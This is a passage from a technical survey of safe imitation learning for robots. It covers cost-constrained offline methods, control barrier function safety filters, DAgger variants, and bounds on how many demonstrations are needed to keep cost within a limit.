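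DemoDICE came closest to DexDICE, with eight successes in ten runs compared with DexDICE's ten, but ten runs are too few to establish a difference. DemoDICE's two failures were timeouts after overly cautious detours, which fits the argument that matching the cautious driver's distribution also copies unhelpful caution.

Seo and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.2 for the robot, twenty times the benchmark value, so DexDICE rejected almost a fifth of the cautious driver's own steps. This stricter boundary probably helped keep the robot clear of the obstacles, but an engineer with a different robot would have to find a suitable value again. One way to do this without risking a collision is to check the policies first in a simulator calibrated to the robot, as Seo and colleagues did. All the real runs took place in one arena, so they don't show how the policy would handle a new arrangement of obstacles.

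## Using a known cost, a model of the dynamics or a watching expert

DexDICE had to estimate which steps were safe because nobody had recorded their costs. Some projects do have the cost of every step, a model of the dynamics, or an expert who can intervene.

### Cloning within a cost limit

The simplest way to use step-by-step costs is to clone only the trajectories within the limit, as one DSRL baseline does. Liu, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), on five simulated tasks with a cost limit of 10. The cloned policies met the limit on all five, but they lost return on tasks where the fastest trajectories also had high costs. On a task where a drone must fly fast between two boundaries, safe-only cloning had a normalised return of 33 out of 100, while the paper's method reached 64.

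*OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) compares the recorded policies with the best policy that meets the cost limit. Data are *conservative* if they come from policies with lower return and lower cost than this best policy, and *tempting* if they come from policies with higher return, which must therefore break the limit. Staying close to conservative data makes the robot slow, and staying close to tempting data makes it unsafe. Reweighting helped when the data covered the full range of behaviour, but not when they were all tempting. OASIS therefore trains a generative model to produce new short trajectories with low cost and high return, and uses learned models to fill in their rewards and costs.

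### Giving the policy a cost budget

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) learns from safe and unsafe trajectories alike by treating cost as an input. At each recorded step $t$, it calculates the return and cost that the rest of the episode went on to accumulate:

$$R_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}r_k,\qquad C_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}c_k.$$

A transformer, the type of network behind language models, receives these two numbers along with the recent states and actions. It learns to predict the recorded action, with a small bonus for varied predictions. In effect, it learns what drivers did when they went on to collect a return of $R_t$ and a cost of $C_t$.

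At deployment, the engineer chooses a target return and a cost budget. After every step, the program subtracts what the robot has earned and spent:

$$R_{t+1}=R_t-r_t,\qquad C_{t+1}=C_t-c_t.$$

If the wheeled robot starts with a budget of 10 and spends three steps in a hazard zone, its budget falls to 7. The network then imitates drivers whose cost from that point on was 7.

The two targets can conflict. Suppose the engineer asks for a return of 20 within a budget of 10, but the best recorded drive within that budget has a return of 12 and a cost of 8. The network might aim for the return and exceed the budget. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add relabelled copies of safe drives to the training data. Here, they would copy the drive and, at every step, add 8 to its remaining return and 2 to its remaining cost. The copy starts with the engineer's targets but keeps the safe drive's actions,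 which teaches the network to put the budget first when it can't meet both.

The table gives averages over the five tasks. A normalised cost of 1 equals the limit.

| Method | Return | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| CDT without relabelled copies | 85.0 | 1.54 | 0 of 5 |
| Ordinary decision transformer with a cost budget added | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
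| Cloning safe trajectories only | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |
| COptiDICE | 50.7 | 2.96 | 2 of 5 |

Relabelling halved the cost and lowered the return by only two points. The same trained network also worked at different budgets. Its actual cost rose with the requested budget but stayed below it, and levelled off when the budget exceeded anything in the data.

The budget influences the policy but doesn't enforce a limit. If the robot exceeds its budget, the network receives a negative budget as input, which never appears in the training data because costs are never negative. The robot also needs to measure reward and cost while it works, not just during data collection.

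### Matching the demonstrator's cost

Sometimes a robot can measure a cost but nobody knows the acceptable limit. Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an electric vehicle that reports its battery temperature but has no specified safe range for it. They take the demonstrator's average cost as the limit.

Their basic method, CCIL, adds a cost penalty to GAIL, the adversarial imitation method. After each batch of practice, it updates the penalty weight, a Lagrange multiplier like the one in ICRL:

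$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,(J_\pi-J_E),$$

where $J_\pi$ and $J_E$ are the average episode costs of the learner and the demonstrator, and $\eta$ is a step size. A second version, MALM, also tunes the weight on practice data held back from policy training. A third, CVAG, has no penalty weight. It improves the imitation while the learner's cost is at or below the demonstrator's, and otherwise works only on reducing cost.

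Shao and colleagues tested these methods on 12 tasks, with ten demonstrations per task and five seeds. The table shows five of the tasks. Each result gives the share of the demonstrator's return that the policy recovered, then how much the policy's cost exceeded the demonstrator's.

| Task | Demonstrator's cost | Cloning | GAIL | CCIL | MALM | CVAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 51 | 81% / 0 | 95% / 7 | 94% / 10 | 95% / 0 | 87% / 0 |
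| CarButton1 | 197 | 57% / 0.1 | 61% / 18 | 58% / 1 | 52% / 13 | 42% / 0 |
| DoggoButton1 | 182 | 35% / 0 | 41% / 12 | 35% / 0 | 30% / 0 | 6% / 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 548 | 71% / 393 | 95% / 392 | 44% / 0 | 81% / 0 | 53% / 0 |
| Walker2d | 130 | 99% / 14 | 99% / 10 | 99% / 1 | 99% / 2 | 97% / 0 |

GAIL exceeded the demonstrator's cost on all 12 tasks. CVAG had no excess cost on seven, MALM on six, and CCIL and plain cloning on five each. But plain cloning's excess costs were far larger, at more than 90 on three tasks.

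A policy with no excess cost can still be unsafe. The PointGoal1 demonstrator had an average cost of 51, about twice the limit of 25 that Ji and colleagues set for Safety Gymnasium, so a policy that matches it is just as unsafe.

### Training with a safe expert and a fast one

DexDICE learned offline from separate cautious and fast demonstrators. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Safe CoR*, use a similar pair to guide a robot that trains by acting and already receives a reward and a cost. They score each state by how close it is to the fast expert's states compared with the safe expert's:

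$$\text{CoR}(s)=\frac{(1+\Delta_{\text{fast}}/3)^{-2}}{(1+\Delta_{\text{fast}}/3)^{-2}+(1+\Delta_{\text{safe}}/3)^{-2}}.$$

Each $\Delta$ is the root-mean-square distance from the state to all of that expert's recorded states. With $\Delta_{\text{fast}}=3$ and $\Delta_{\text{safe}}=6$, the score is 0.69. Training adds 0.1 times the score to the reward and 0.01 times the score to the cost, so driving like the fast expert increases both, and the added cost leaves less room for violations.

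This score is a crude measure of similarity. The mean squared distance to a set of states equals the squared distance to the set's average state, plus the set's variance. So if both experts drive all over the same room, the score is close to 0.5 almost everywhere. A constant score of 0.5 would add 0.005 to the cost of each step, which is equivalent to lowering the Goal task's limit from 0.025 to 0.020 per step. Some of the safety gain may come from this stricter limit, but the experiments don't include a run that only lowers the limit.

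Kwon and colleagues added the score to existing constrained algorithms and tested three of them on a real wheeled robot, a Jackal, with a cost limit of 25 per episode:

| Algorithm | Return without and with the score | Cost without and with the score |
|---|---|---|
| SDAC | 9.4 → 13.0 | 112.5 → 58.1 |
| CPO | 8.9 → 16.3 | 36.2 → 12.6 |
| OffTRC | 21.6 → 22.0 | 16.5 → 17.3 |

The paper's abstract reports 39% better performance and 88% fewer violations on this robot. Those figures match only SDAC's results, and SDAC's cost was still more than twice the limit. CPO improved more convincingly, and OffTRC was already within the limit. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, adding the score reduced SDAC's success rate from 17% to 2%.

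### When the cost labels are wrong

A missing cost label, like a lucky episode, can make a careless policy look safe. For example, if a faulty sensor records a cost of 0 for a drive whose true cost was 40, and that drive has the highest return in the log, CDT's relabelling step would select it as the best safe drive at every budget and copy it many times.

To reduce this risk, Liu and colleagues sample from several trajectories near the best one and remove isolated points from the plot of cost against return. This can remove rare errors, but not consistent ones. If a sensor randomly misses 30% of unsafe steps, a policy whose recorded cost equals the budget of 10 has a true cost of about 14.

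Matching the demonstrator's cost is less sensitive to this error. If the same sensor measures both the demonstrator and the learner, it underestimates both costs by 30% and the comparison remains valid. Neither approach helps if the sensor never detects one type of hazard, such as glass doors.

### A barrier function for a braking robot

Engineers can use a model of the dynamics to build a safety filter based on a *control barrier function*, a formula $h$ that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones.

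Suppose the wheeled robot is heading straight for a hazard zone. Its distance from the zone is $d$, its speed is $v$, and its acceleration $u$ can be anything from $-a$ (full braking) to $a$. The model is simple: distance falls at the rate $v$, and speed changes at the rate $u$. Full braking takes a distance of $v^2/(2a)$, so a natural barrier function is the distance that would be left after stopping:

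$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The robot must never let $h$ become negative. It is enough to require

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge -k\,h$$

for some positive constant $k$. Then $h$ can shrink no faster than $h(0)e^{-kt}$, which never reaches zero. Here $dh/dt=-v-vu/a$. Substituting this and solving for $u$ gives

$$u\le a\left(\frac{k\,h}{v}-1\right).$$

Among the accelerations that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the cloned policy's output $u_{\text{clone}}$. In one dimension, that is the smaller of $u_{\text{clone}}$ and the bound. In the table, the robot moves at 1 m/s, with $u_{\text{clone}}=0.2$, $a=1$ and $k=1$.

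| Distance to the zone | $h$ | Highest permitted $u$ | Action after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2, unchanged |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0, full braking |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 | −1.1 | No permitted action exists |

A larger $k$ makes the filter intervene later. With $k=3$, it would leave the policy's action unchanged at one metre. For robots with several motors, the condition is usually still linear in the action, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem called a *quadratic program* at each control step.

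As long as $h$ is not negative, full braking always satisfies the condition in this example. However, the guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the real brakes manage 0.8 m/s² instead of 1, a robot travelling at 1 m/s from half a metre away enters the zone at about 0.45 m/s. A push or a bad distance reading can also put the robot in the situation in the last row. The same happens when two conditions conflict, for example if a robot carrying liquid must not brake harder than 0.5 m/s². Engineers therefore need to decide in advance what the robot does when no action is permitted.

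Planning with several models can reduce the risk from model error. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) trains five networks to predict the robot's motion and simulates each candidate plan several times. It discards a plan if too many of the simulations break a constraint, or if any simulation ends far from states from which the robot has previously completed the task. On a da Vinci surgical robot, SAVED succeeded more than 75% of the time in the first 50 training iterations, compared with less than 5% for the comparison algorithms. Disagreement between the networks shows where data are scarce, but it can't reveal an error that all five share.

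### Learning the barrier from demonstrations

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, study a robot with known dynamics, unknown hazards and a controller that does the task without regard to safety. They learn a constraint from the demonstrations by inverse constraint learning, with this controller in place of a known reward, and use the constraint to label new simulated trajectories as safe or unsafe. They then train a neural network as a barrier function that is positive in the safe states, negative in the unsafe ones, and consistent with the barrier condition along the safe steps.

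The table gives the share of test runs with a collision, then the share that reached the goal. ROCBF is an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe.

| Task | Learned from demonstrations | Trained with the true safety labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D robot | 0% / 81% | 0% / 86% | 0% / 10% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% | 5% / 95% |
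| Car at constant speed | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% | 69% / 6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% | 75% / 0% |

The learned barrier performed nearly as well as the one trained with true labels, except on the quadrotor. Part of that gap arose because Yang and Sibai, to save time, searched a coarse grid of actions during most of the training and trained the barrier only at the end. Training it in every round reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3%. The barrier still doesn't guarantee safety, because a neural network can satisfy the barrier condition on its training data and violate it elsewhere.

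### Putting the filter into the training loss

A filter usually needs the robot's exact state, which a camera may not provide. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, avoid this by using the filter only during training. They minimise

$$\|\pi(y)-u_{\text{expert}}\|^2-\lambda\log p_{\text{safe}}\bigl(f(x,\pi(y))\bigr),$$

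where $y$ is what the car observes, $x$ is its true state, $f$ is a learned model of the dynamics, and $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the estimated probability that the next state is safe. The first term is ordinary cloning. The second makes an error towards the wall more expensive than an equal error away from it.

The safety estimate needs no human labels. Every state on a successful run counts as safe. States on failed runs count as unsafe unless they are close to safe ones, since a car that crashes may have been driving safely for most of the lap.

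In simulated racing from camera images, the policy completed 50 consecutive laps after about 80 rounds of training, averaging 5.67 seconds per lap, 18% slower than the expert. A policy trained without the safety term never completed more than ten. Cao and colleagues report that results varied a lot during training and that they stopped when a policy completed 50 laps for the second time, so the 50-lap result reflects performance near a peak. On an easier task, following the track at 1 m/s, both policies completed 50 laps.

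### Filters on diffusion and vision-language-action policies

*Diffusion policies* generate a short sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. *Vision-language-action* (VLA) models choose actions from camera images and a written instruction. Both usually learn from demonstrations and offer no safety guarantee of their own. Barrier functions are attractive for these policies because engineers can add them without retraining. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) also notes that they are fast to compute and interfere little with the policy.

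But even a minimal correction can push the robot into states that no demonstrator visited. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on three simulated manipulation tasks with a moving obstacle. A diffusion policy succeeded in 70% of runs without a filter and in 4% with a barrier function.

The alternative, PACS, keeps the robot on its intended path and changes only its speed. It plans a stopping motion and checks that the robot could complete it before any nearby object, moving at its assumed top speed, could reach the robot. If the check fails, the robot performs the last stopping motion that passed. PACS succeeded in 69% of runs under the same no-contact rule. In tests on a real robot arm working close to people or a model face, every run without PACS violated a safety limit, while runs with PACS had no violations and a similar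 success rate of about 80%.

A robot that can only brake will never get past a fixed obstacle on its path. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines a barrier function with a suggested route around the obstacle and back to the original path. Compared with a barrier function alone, this increased the share of simulated episodes without a collision from 64.7% to 69.1%. The share that also completed the task rose only from 47.2% to 49.7%, or about eight more episodes out of 320, and that share fell on one of the four groups of tasks.

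Both filters treat the barrier as a strict constraint, yet collisions occurred in about a third of episodes. The constraint applies to an ellipsoid drawn around each obstacle, so the collisions may result from differences between this simplified model and the simulated scene.

Changing the demonstrations can also help. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses part of a fixed recording budget to show different ways of doing the task, such as approaching from the left or along a curve. When the filter later pushes the robot aside, the robot is more likely to be in a state that the training data covers. In tests on a real arm, the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 0% to as much as 90%. Huang and colleagues prove that the extra recordings bring the training data closer to filtered deployment if they are closer to it than the standard recordings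 are. Nobody can check this condition before deployment, because the states the robot reaches depend on the filter and the obstacles.

Some hazards, such as spilling the contents of a bag, have no simple distance formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a filter that works on a learned representation of such scenes. When applied to both a strong and a weak diffusion policy, the filter did not interfere unnecessarily with the strong one. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), however, a filter that switches abruptly to a safe controller prevented spills but also stopped the policy from lifting the bag. A safe-or-unsafe classifier contributes to this problem because its output barely changes until the last moment, so the filter has little basis for a small, early correction.

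### DAgger: correcting the learner where it goes wrong

In DAgger, an expert supplies corrections for the states that the learner's own errors lead to. The algorithm, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, has four steps:

1. Clone the initial demonstrations.
2. Collect new episodes in which the expert and the learner share control.
3. Have the expert supply the correct action for every state the robot visited.
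4. Add these corrections to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and repeat with a smaller share of control for the expert.

If the expert's share of control starts at 100% and halves each round, the learner has nearly 90% by the fourth round. Because the learner's mistakes are actually carried out, DAgger can cause violations during training that offline cloning would not.

It also requires a lot of labelling. Twenty rounds of ten 1,000-step episodes need 200,000 corrections. A computer controller can produce these automatically, as in the racing study, but a person would find it much harder to give the right steering angle for every moment of someone else's drive.

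### Deciding when the expert takes over

Safety-gated versions of DAgger give the expert control only when the learner seems likely to go wrong. SafeDAgger trains a classifier to predict when the learner's action will differ too much from the expert's, and gives the expert control at those moments. Another approach trains several copies of the policy and calls the expert when their actions disagree. In human-gated versions, such as HG-DAgger, the expert watches and decides when to intervene.

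If the expert controls 5% of the steps and labels only those, the 200,000 corrections fall to 10,000. Violations should fall too, if control switches to the expert in time. But in a human-gated system, someone still has to watch all 200,000 steps, which takes more than five and a half hours at ten steps per second.

An automatic gate can fail because its classifier is least reliable in unfamiliar states, where the robot most needs help. Cao and colleagues add that SafeDAgger becomes less effective when the expert takes risks. Its gate checks whether the learner agrees with the expert, so an unsafe action can pass if the expert would have done the same.

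With a human supervisor, the main danger is delay. A robot moving at speed $v$ needs a distance of

$$v\,t_{\text{react}}+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop after the supervisor notices a problem, where $t_{\text{react}}$ is the reaction time. At 1 m/s with braking of 1 m/s², an alert supervisor who reacts in half a second needs one metre. A tired one who takes 1.5 seconds needs two.

Late interventions also produce poor training data. If the supervisor takes over just before a hazard zone, the new examples include hard braking at the edge but not the gentle turn that would have made it unnecessary, so the retrained policy may keep approaching the zone in the same way. Engineers could ask the supervisor to also label the last few seconds before each takeover, or treat those seconds as unsafe examples. They should also not count every uninterrupted step as approved, because a violation that a tired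 supervisor misses would then become a demonstration for the robot to copy.

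## How many demonstrations theory requires

Demonstrations must provide enough data to determine which action the demonstrator takes in each state, where the constraint begins, and what to do in dangerous states that rarely occur. A dataset can be sufficient for one of these but not the others. Most of the theory concerns the demonstrator's actions.

### From one mistake to a bound on cost

Suppose a cloned policy differs from the demonstrator in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, measured in the states that the demonstrator visits. Until its first different action, the clone drives exactly as the demonstrator would, so the chance that it departs at some point in $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a departure, the worst case is a cost of 1 at every remaining step, and there are at most $T$ of those:

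$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clone}}[C]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[C]\;\le\; T\varepsilon\times T=\varepsilon T^2 .$$

Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of this form in 2010. If a clone copies 99.99% of actions correctly ($\varepsilon=0.0001$) in episodes of 1,000 steps ($T=1{,}000$), it departs from the demonstrator's behavior in at most 10% of episodes, and its extra cost is at most 100. That is four times the limit of 25 that Ji and colleagues use for Safety Gymnasium, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the clone stays within the limit.

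Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, note that a first mistake at step $t$ has probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and can affect only the $T-t+1$ steps from there to the end. Multiplying these two quantities and summing over all steps gives 48 instead of 100, still nearly twice the limit of 25. For the simple bound to guarantee 25, the clone could differ from the demonstrator in only one of every 40,000 steps.

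The bound grows with $T$ rather than $T^2$ when the constraint limits the probability of any violation in an episode. If the demonstrator never commits a violation, the clone commits one in at most a fraction $T\varepsilon$ of episodes.

The second factor of $T$ comes from assuming that the robot never recovers from a mistake. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define a recoverability parameter $\mu$, which for cost is the most that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $\mu T\varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate in the states that the clone reaches. With $\mu=5$, $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon'=0.0001$, that is 0.5. Ordinary demonstrations can be used to estimate $\varepsilon$, the error rate in the states that the demonstrator reaches, but estimating $\varepsilon'$ also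 requires the demonstrator's choice of action in the clone's states, which DAgger collects.

### States that no demonstration visits

To relate $\varepsilon$ to the number of demonstrations $N$, Rajaraman and colleagues consider a task with $S$ distinct states and a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. The clone copies every demonstrated action, so at each step it can go wrong only in states that no demonstration visited at that step. The probability that the demonstrator is in such a state is called the *missing mass*.

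If the demonstrator is in some state with probability $p$ at a given step, all $N$ independent drives miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. Its average contribution to the missing mass is therefore $p(1-p)^N$. Common states contribute little because the log almost certainly contains them, and extremely rare ones contribute little because the robot hardly ever needs them. The worst states are those with $p$ near $1/N$. Summing over all the states gives

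$$\varepsilon\le\frac{4S}{9N},\qquad \text{extra cost}\le\frac{4ST^2}{9N}.$$

A robot with only 100 distinguishable situations and episodes of 1,000 steps needs about 1.8 million demonstrations to keep the extra cost below 25. The human data sets in earlier sections contain between 40 and 320 demonstrations.

Engineers can estimate the missing mass from the log. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of states that appear exactly once, divided by $N$. If 12 of 200 drives were each in a state at step 50 that no other drive was in at that step, the next drive has roughly a 6% chance of being in a new state then. For continuous states, the estimate depends on how finely the engineer divides them.

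Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on the $T^2$ by more than a constant factor. In their worst-case example, any wrong action sends the learner to a state that it can never leave. Letting the learner query the demonstrator doesn't help, because no advice can get the learner out of that state.

Knowing the dynamics does help. Their algorithm copies the demonstrator in states that appear in one half of the log, and elsewhere uses the dynamics to find actions that reproduce the state visits in the other half. This replaces $T^2$ with $T^{1.5}$, which is about 32 times smaller for 1,000 steps, though the calculation is hard to do exactly.

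### When the quadratic term disappears

The missing-mass calculation treats each step as a separate problem, so what the clone learns at step 50 doesn't help it at step 51. Real policies are usually one network that applies the same rule throughout the episode, which changes the number of demonstrations the theory requires.

Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of deterministic rules that includes the demonstrator's. Let $q$ be the probability that some candidate disagrees with the demonstrator at least once in an episode. That candidate fits all $N$ demonstrations with probability $(1-q)^N\le e^{-qN}$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that still fits the log has

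$$q\le\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the episode length $T$, because a longer episode also gives more chances to detect a bad rule. The extra cost is at most $qT$, which is linear in $T$.

Foster and colleagues prove a version for policies that output probabilities, trained with the log-likelihood loss from the first section. The loss of return is at most $8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)/N$, where $R$ is the largest possible total in an episode, and the same bound holds for cost. With a million candidate policies, $R=1{,}000$ and 95% confidence, guaranteeing an extra cost of at most 25 takes about 5,600 demonstrations. A small network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each has far more than a million possible settings, and the same formula gives 35 million demonstrations. The result shows how the requirement changes with episode length, but it does not give a useful estimate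 of how many demonstrations a neural network needs.

The quadratic term returns if the rule differs at every step, because $\ln|\Pi|$ then grows with $T$. It can also return if no candidate matches the demonstrator, for example when the driver saw the whole room but the robot has only a few distance readings. If even the best candidate errs at a rate of 0.0001 per step, the worst-case extra cost is 100 again, however many demonstrations there are.

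If the demonstrator makes random choices, the error falls with $1/\sqrt N$ instead of $1/N$, and Foster and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations must grow with $T^2$ in the worst case. Ignoring constants, limiting the error to 25 out of a total of 1,000 requires $40\ln|\Pi|$ demonstrations from a consistent demonstrator and $1{,}600\ln|\Pi|$ from a random one.

This penalty can disappear, however, when the goal is safety. Foster and colleagues bound the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the clone's episodes and the demonstrator's. The bound is $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$, even for random demonstrators. If the demonstrator never commits a violation, the clone's probability of committing one can't exceed this distance. With a million candidate policies, about 3,400 demonstrations keep that probability below 1%. The demonstrator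 can pass an obstacle on the left or the right at random without weakening this guarantee, as long as both are safe.

Closeness to the demonstrator is not always the right target, though. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) shows that a cloned policy's KL divergence from the demonstrator falls roughly with $1/N$ in tasks with finitely many states. The divergence becomes infinite if the clone gives zero probability to an action the demonstrator might take, so this clone adds one to the count of every action. Suppose there are five actions, and a state occurs 95 times in the log, always with the same action. The clone still gives the other four a combined probability of 4%. That hardly affects the divergence, but it would be dangerous beside a stairwell, where one of those actions could cause a fall. Taking the most frequent action avoids the problem.

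### Why continuous actions can be worse

The bounds above count each action as right or wrong, but a predicted steering angle is almost never exactly right. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner's average error can fall in proportion to $1/N$ even if none of its actions is exactly right. In that case $\varepsilon=1$, and the bounds give no useful guarantee. Performance depends instead on whether small errors shrink or grow over time.

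Execution error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, $T$. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which the worst-case execution error is at least about $1.05^T$ times the training error, up to a ceiling. At that rate, a training error of 0.001 leads to an execution error of 1 after 142 steps. If doubling the number of demonstrations halves the training error, each doubling delays that point by only 14 steps. The demonstrator in these tasks has zero cost in every episode.

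A simplified example shows how this happens. Let $x$ be the robot's distance from its intended path, and suppose that

$$x_{t+1}=\pm1.05\,x_t+u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the correction and the learner doesn't know the sign. The demonstrator always stayed on the path, so the log doesn't reveal it. If the sign is plus, the correction $u=-1.05x$ removes the error in one step. If it is minus, the same correction more than doubles the error at every step.

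The example is unstable without control. The theorem is more surprising because it covers systems in which disturbances die out both without control and under the demonstrator's control. Copying the demonstrator's visible actions cancels an effect that kept one system that fits the demonstrations stable. The correction that would stabilise it again destabilises another system that fits them equally well.

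This result covers every method that learns only from recorded data, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the policy is smooth and either is deterministic or adds the same random noise in every state. In a simulation of the difficult task, the clone's error on held-out data kept falling during training while its error in execution rose. Random actions did better than any learned policy. Diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning, and executing several actions at a time without new observations avoided the exponential growth. Executing actions this way may be unsafe for a robot near people, since it can't react until the sequence ends.

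Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the error grows only in proportion to $T$ if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator corrects deviations. An operator could create this spread by nudging the robot off course while recording, preferably well away from hazards. If the dynamics are known, the learner can instead consider only policies that keep the robot stable.

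These are worst cases, and ordinary tasks may be much easier. On the simulated walker Walker2d, which has continuous actions, Foster and colleagues found that normalised return did not fall as episodes got longer.

### When the demonstrator changes habits

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* states the usual assumption that the trajectories are independent and all come from one fixed expert policy. Recorded human demonstrations often violate both conditions.

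Suppose an operator changes how they drive halfway through the recording, and the two habits conflict in 2% of states. Whichever habit the clone copies in those states, it disagrees with half of the log's entries for them, so its error rate against the log is at least 1%. Over 1,000 steps, $T\varepsilon$ is then at least 10, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The clone may still be safe if both habits are safe and it sticks to one of them. If it alternates, it can end up between the two routes, and recording more drives with the same mix of habits won't fix that.

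Drives from one session also resemble each other, because the operator's mood and the arrangement of the room stay the same. If $m$ drives share a session and the correlation between them is $r$, then $N$ drives are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones for estimating an average. With 320 drives in four sessions of 80 and a correlation of only 0.1, that is 36. Many short sessions in different conditions are therefore worth more than a few long ones.

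### Finding the edge of the constraint

A learner can copy a cautious driver perfectly without knowing where the danger starts. For finding that limit, the number of drives matters less than whether the driver has a reason to go near it. If the driver's closest approach to an obstacle on each drive is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 metre outside the true limit, the closest of 9 drives is on average 10 centimetres from the limit, and the closest of 99 is 1 centimetre from it. But if the driver always keeps an extra 30 centimetres clear, the gap never falls below 30 centimetres, however many drives the learner sees.

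*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* makes this precise for tasks with finitely many states and actions. Its theorem guarantees a unique constraint if there are as many different expert policies as state-action pairs, none is a mixture of the others, and the constraint restricts each of them. With 100 states and 5 actions, that means 500 experts with suitably different goals. The paper therefore aims for a policy at least as safe as the expert, which doesn't require finding the exact constraint.

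Lindner and colleagues ask how many demonstrators CoCoRL needs before its safe set contains the best safe policy for a new goal. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of the features and that everyone drives optimally for a goal drawn from the same distribution. Under these assumptions, only the corners of the true safe region matter. With 10 corners and a 5% chance of missing the right one, their formula gives about 1,060 demonstrators. Applying the missing-mass argument to corners instead of states reduces this to 74. But the number of corners can rise steeply with the number of features. Each demonstrator also has to supply enough trajectories to estimate their average behaviour, and halving the permitted error in cost quadruples the number of trajectories required.

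For inverse constrained reinforcement learning, Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an upper bound of

$$n\le\widetilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\right),$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in estimated future cost, and the tilde hides logarithms. The factor $\sigma$ grows when breaking the rule brings only a small gain in reward, so the rules that are barely worth breaking are the hardest to infer. It also contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the whole bound includes a factor of about a trillion. Here $n$ counts steps in which the learner explores the environment and sees what the expert would do there, not recorded episodes. Yue and colleagues leave lower bounds to future work, so the true requirement may be far smaller.

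A more practical approach is to check whether the existing log contains enough demonstrations. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the user chooses a confidence level, and the method either returns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence or reports that there are too few trajectories. But more trajectories won't correct a bad assumption about the demonstrator. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) suggests that, if the expert is suboptimal, its method would find a different constraint under which the expert's behaviour looks optimal.

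### A hazard met once in 500 episodes

Suppose that a door opens into the robot's path once in 500 episodes. The probability that $N$ independent demonstrations include it at least once is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{500}\right)^N .$$

| Demonstrations | Chance that the log contains the door |
|---|---|
| 40 | 8% |
| 347 | 50% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,497 | 95% |
| 2,301 | 99% |

The log therefore needs about 1,500 episodes before the hazard is likely to appear even once, and one example is a poor basis for learning a response. A 95% chance of at least ten examples requires about 7,850 episodes.

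Keeping only the safe episodes makes this worse. If the demonstrator handles the door safely half the time and the engineer discards the failures, the hazard appears in only about one in 1,000 of the remaining episodes. The engineer then needs almost 3,000 safe episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from demonstrations without violations. In Papadopoulos and Vouros's study, the human demonstrators violated no constraints in 40 episodes per task. With 95% confidence, this rules out a violation rate above 7.2% on each task, but the rate could still be 5%.

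A robot that took 40 unsafe steps every time it encountered the door would add only 0.08 to its average cost, and could satisfy both a cost limit of 25 and a 1% limit on the probability of a violation. But a fleet that runs 5,000 episodes a day would encounter the door about ten times daily. If each encounter could injure someone, neither limit would be strict enough.

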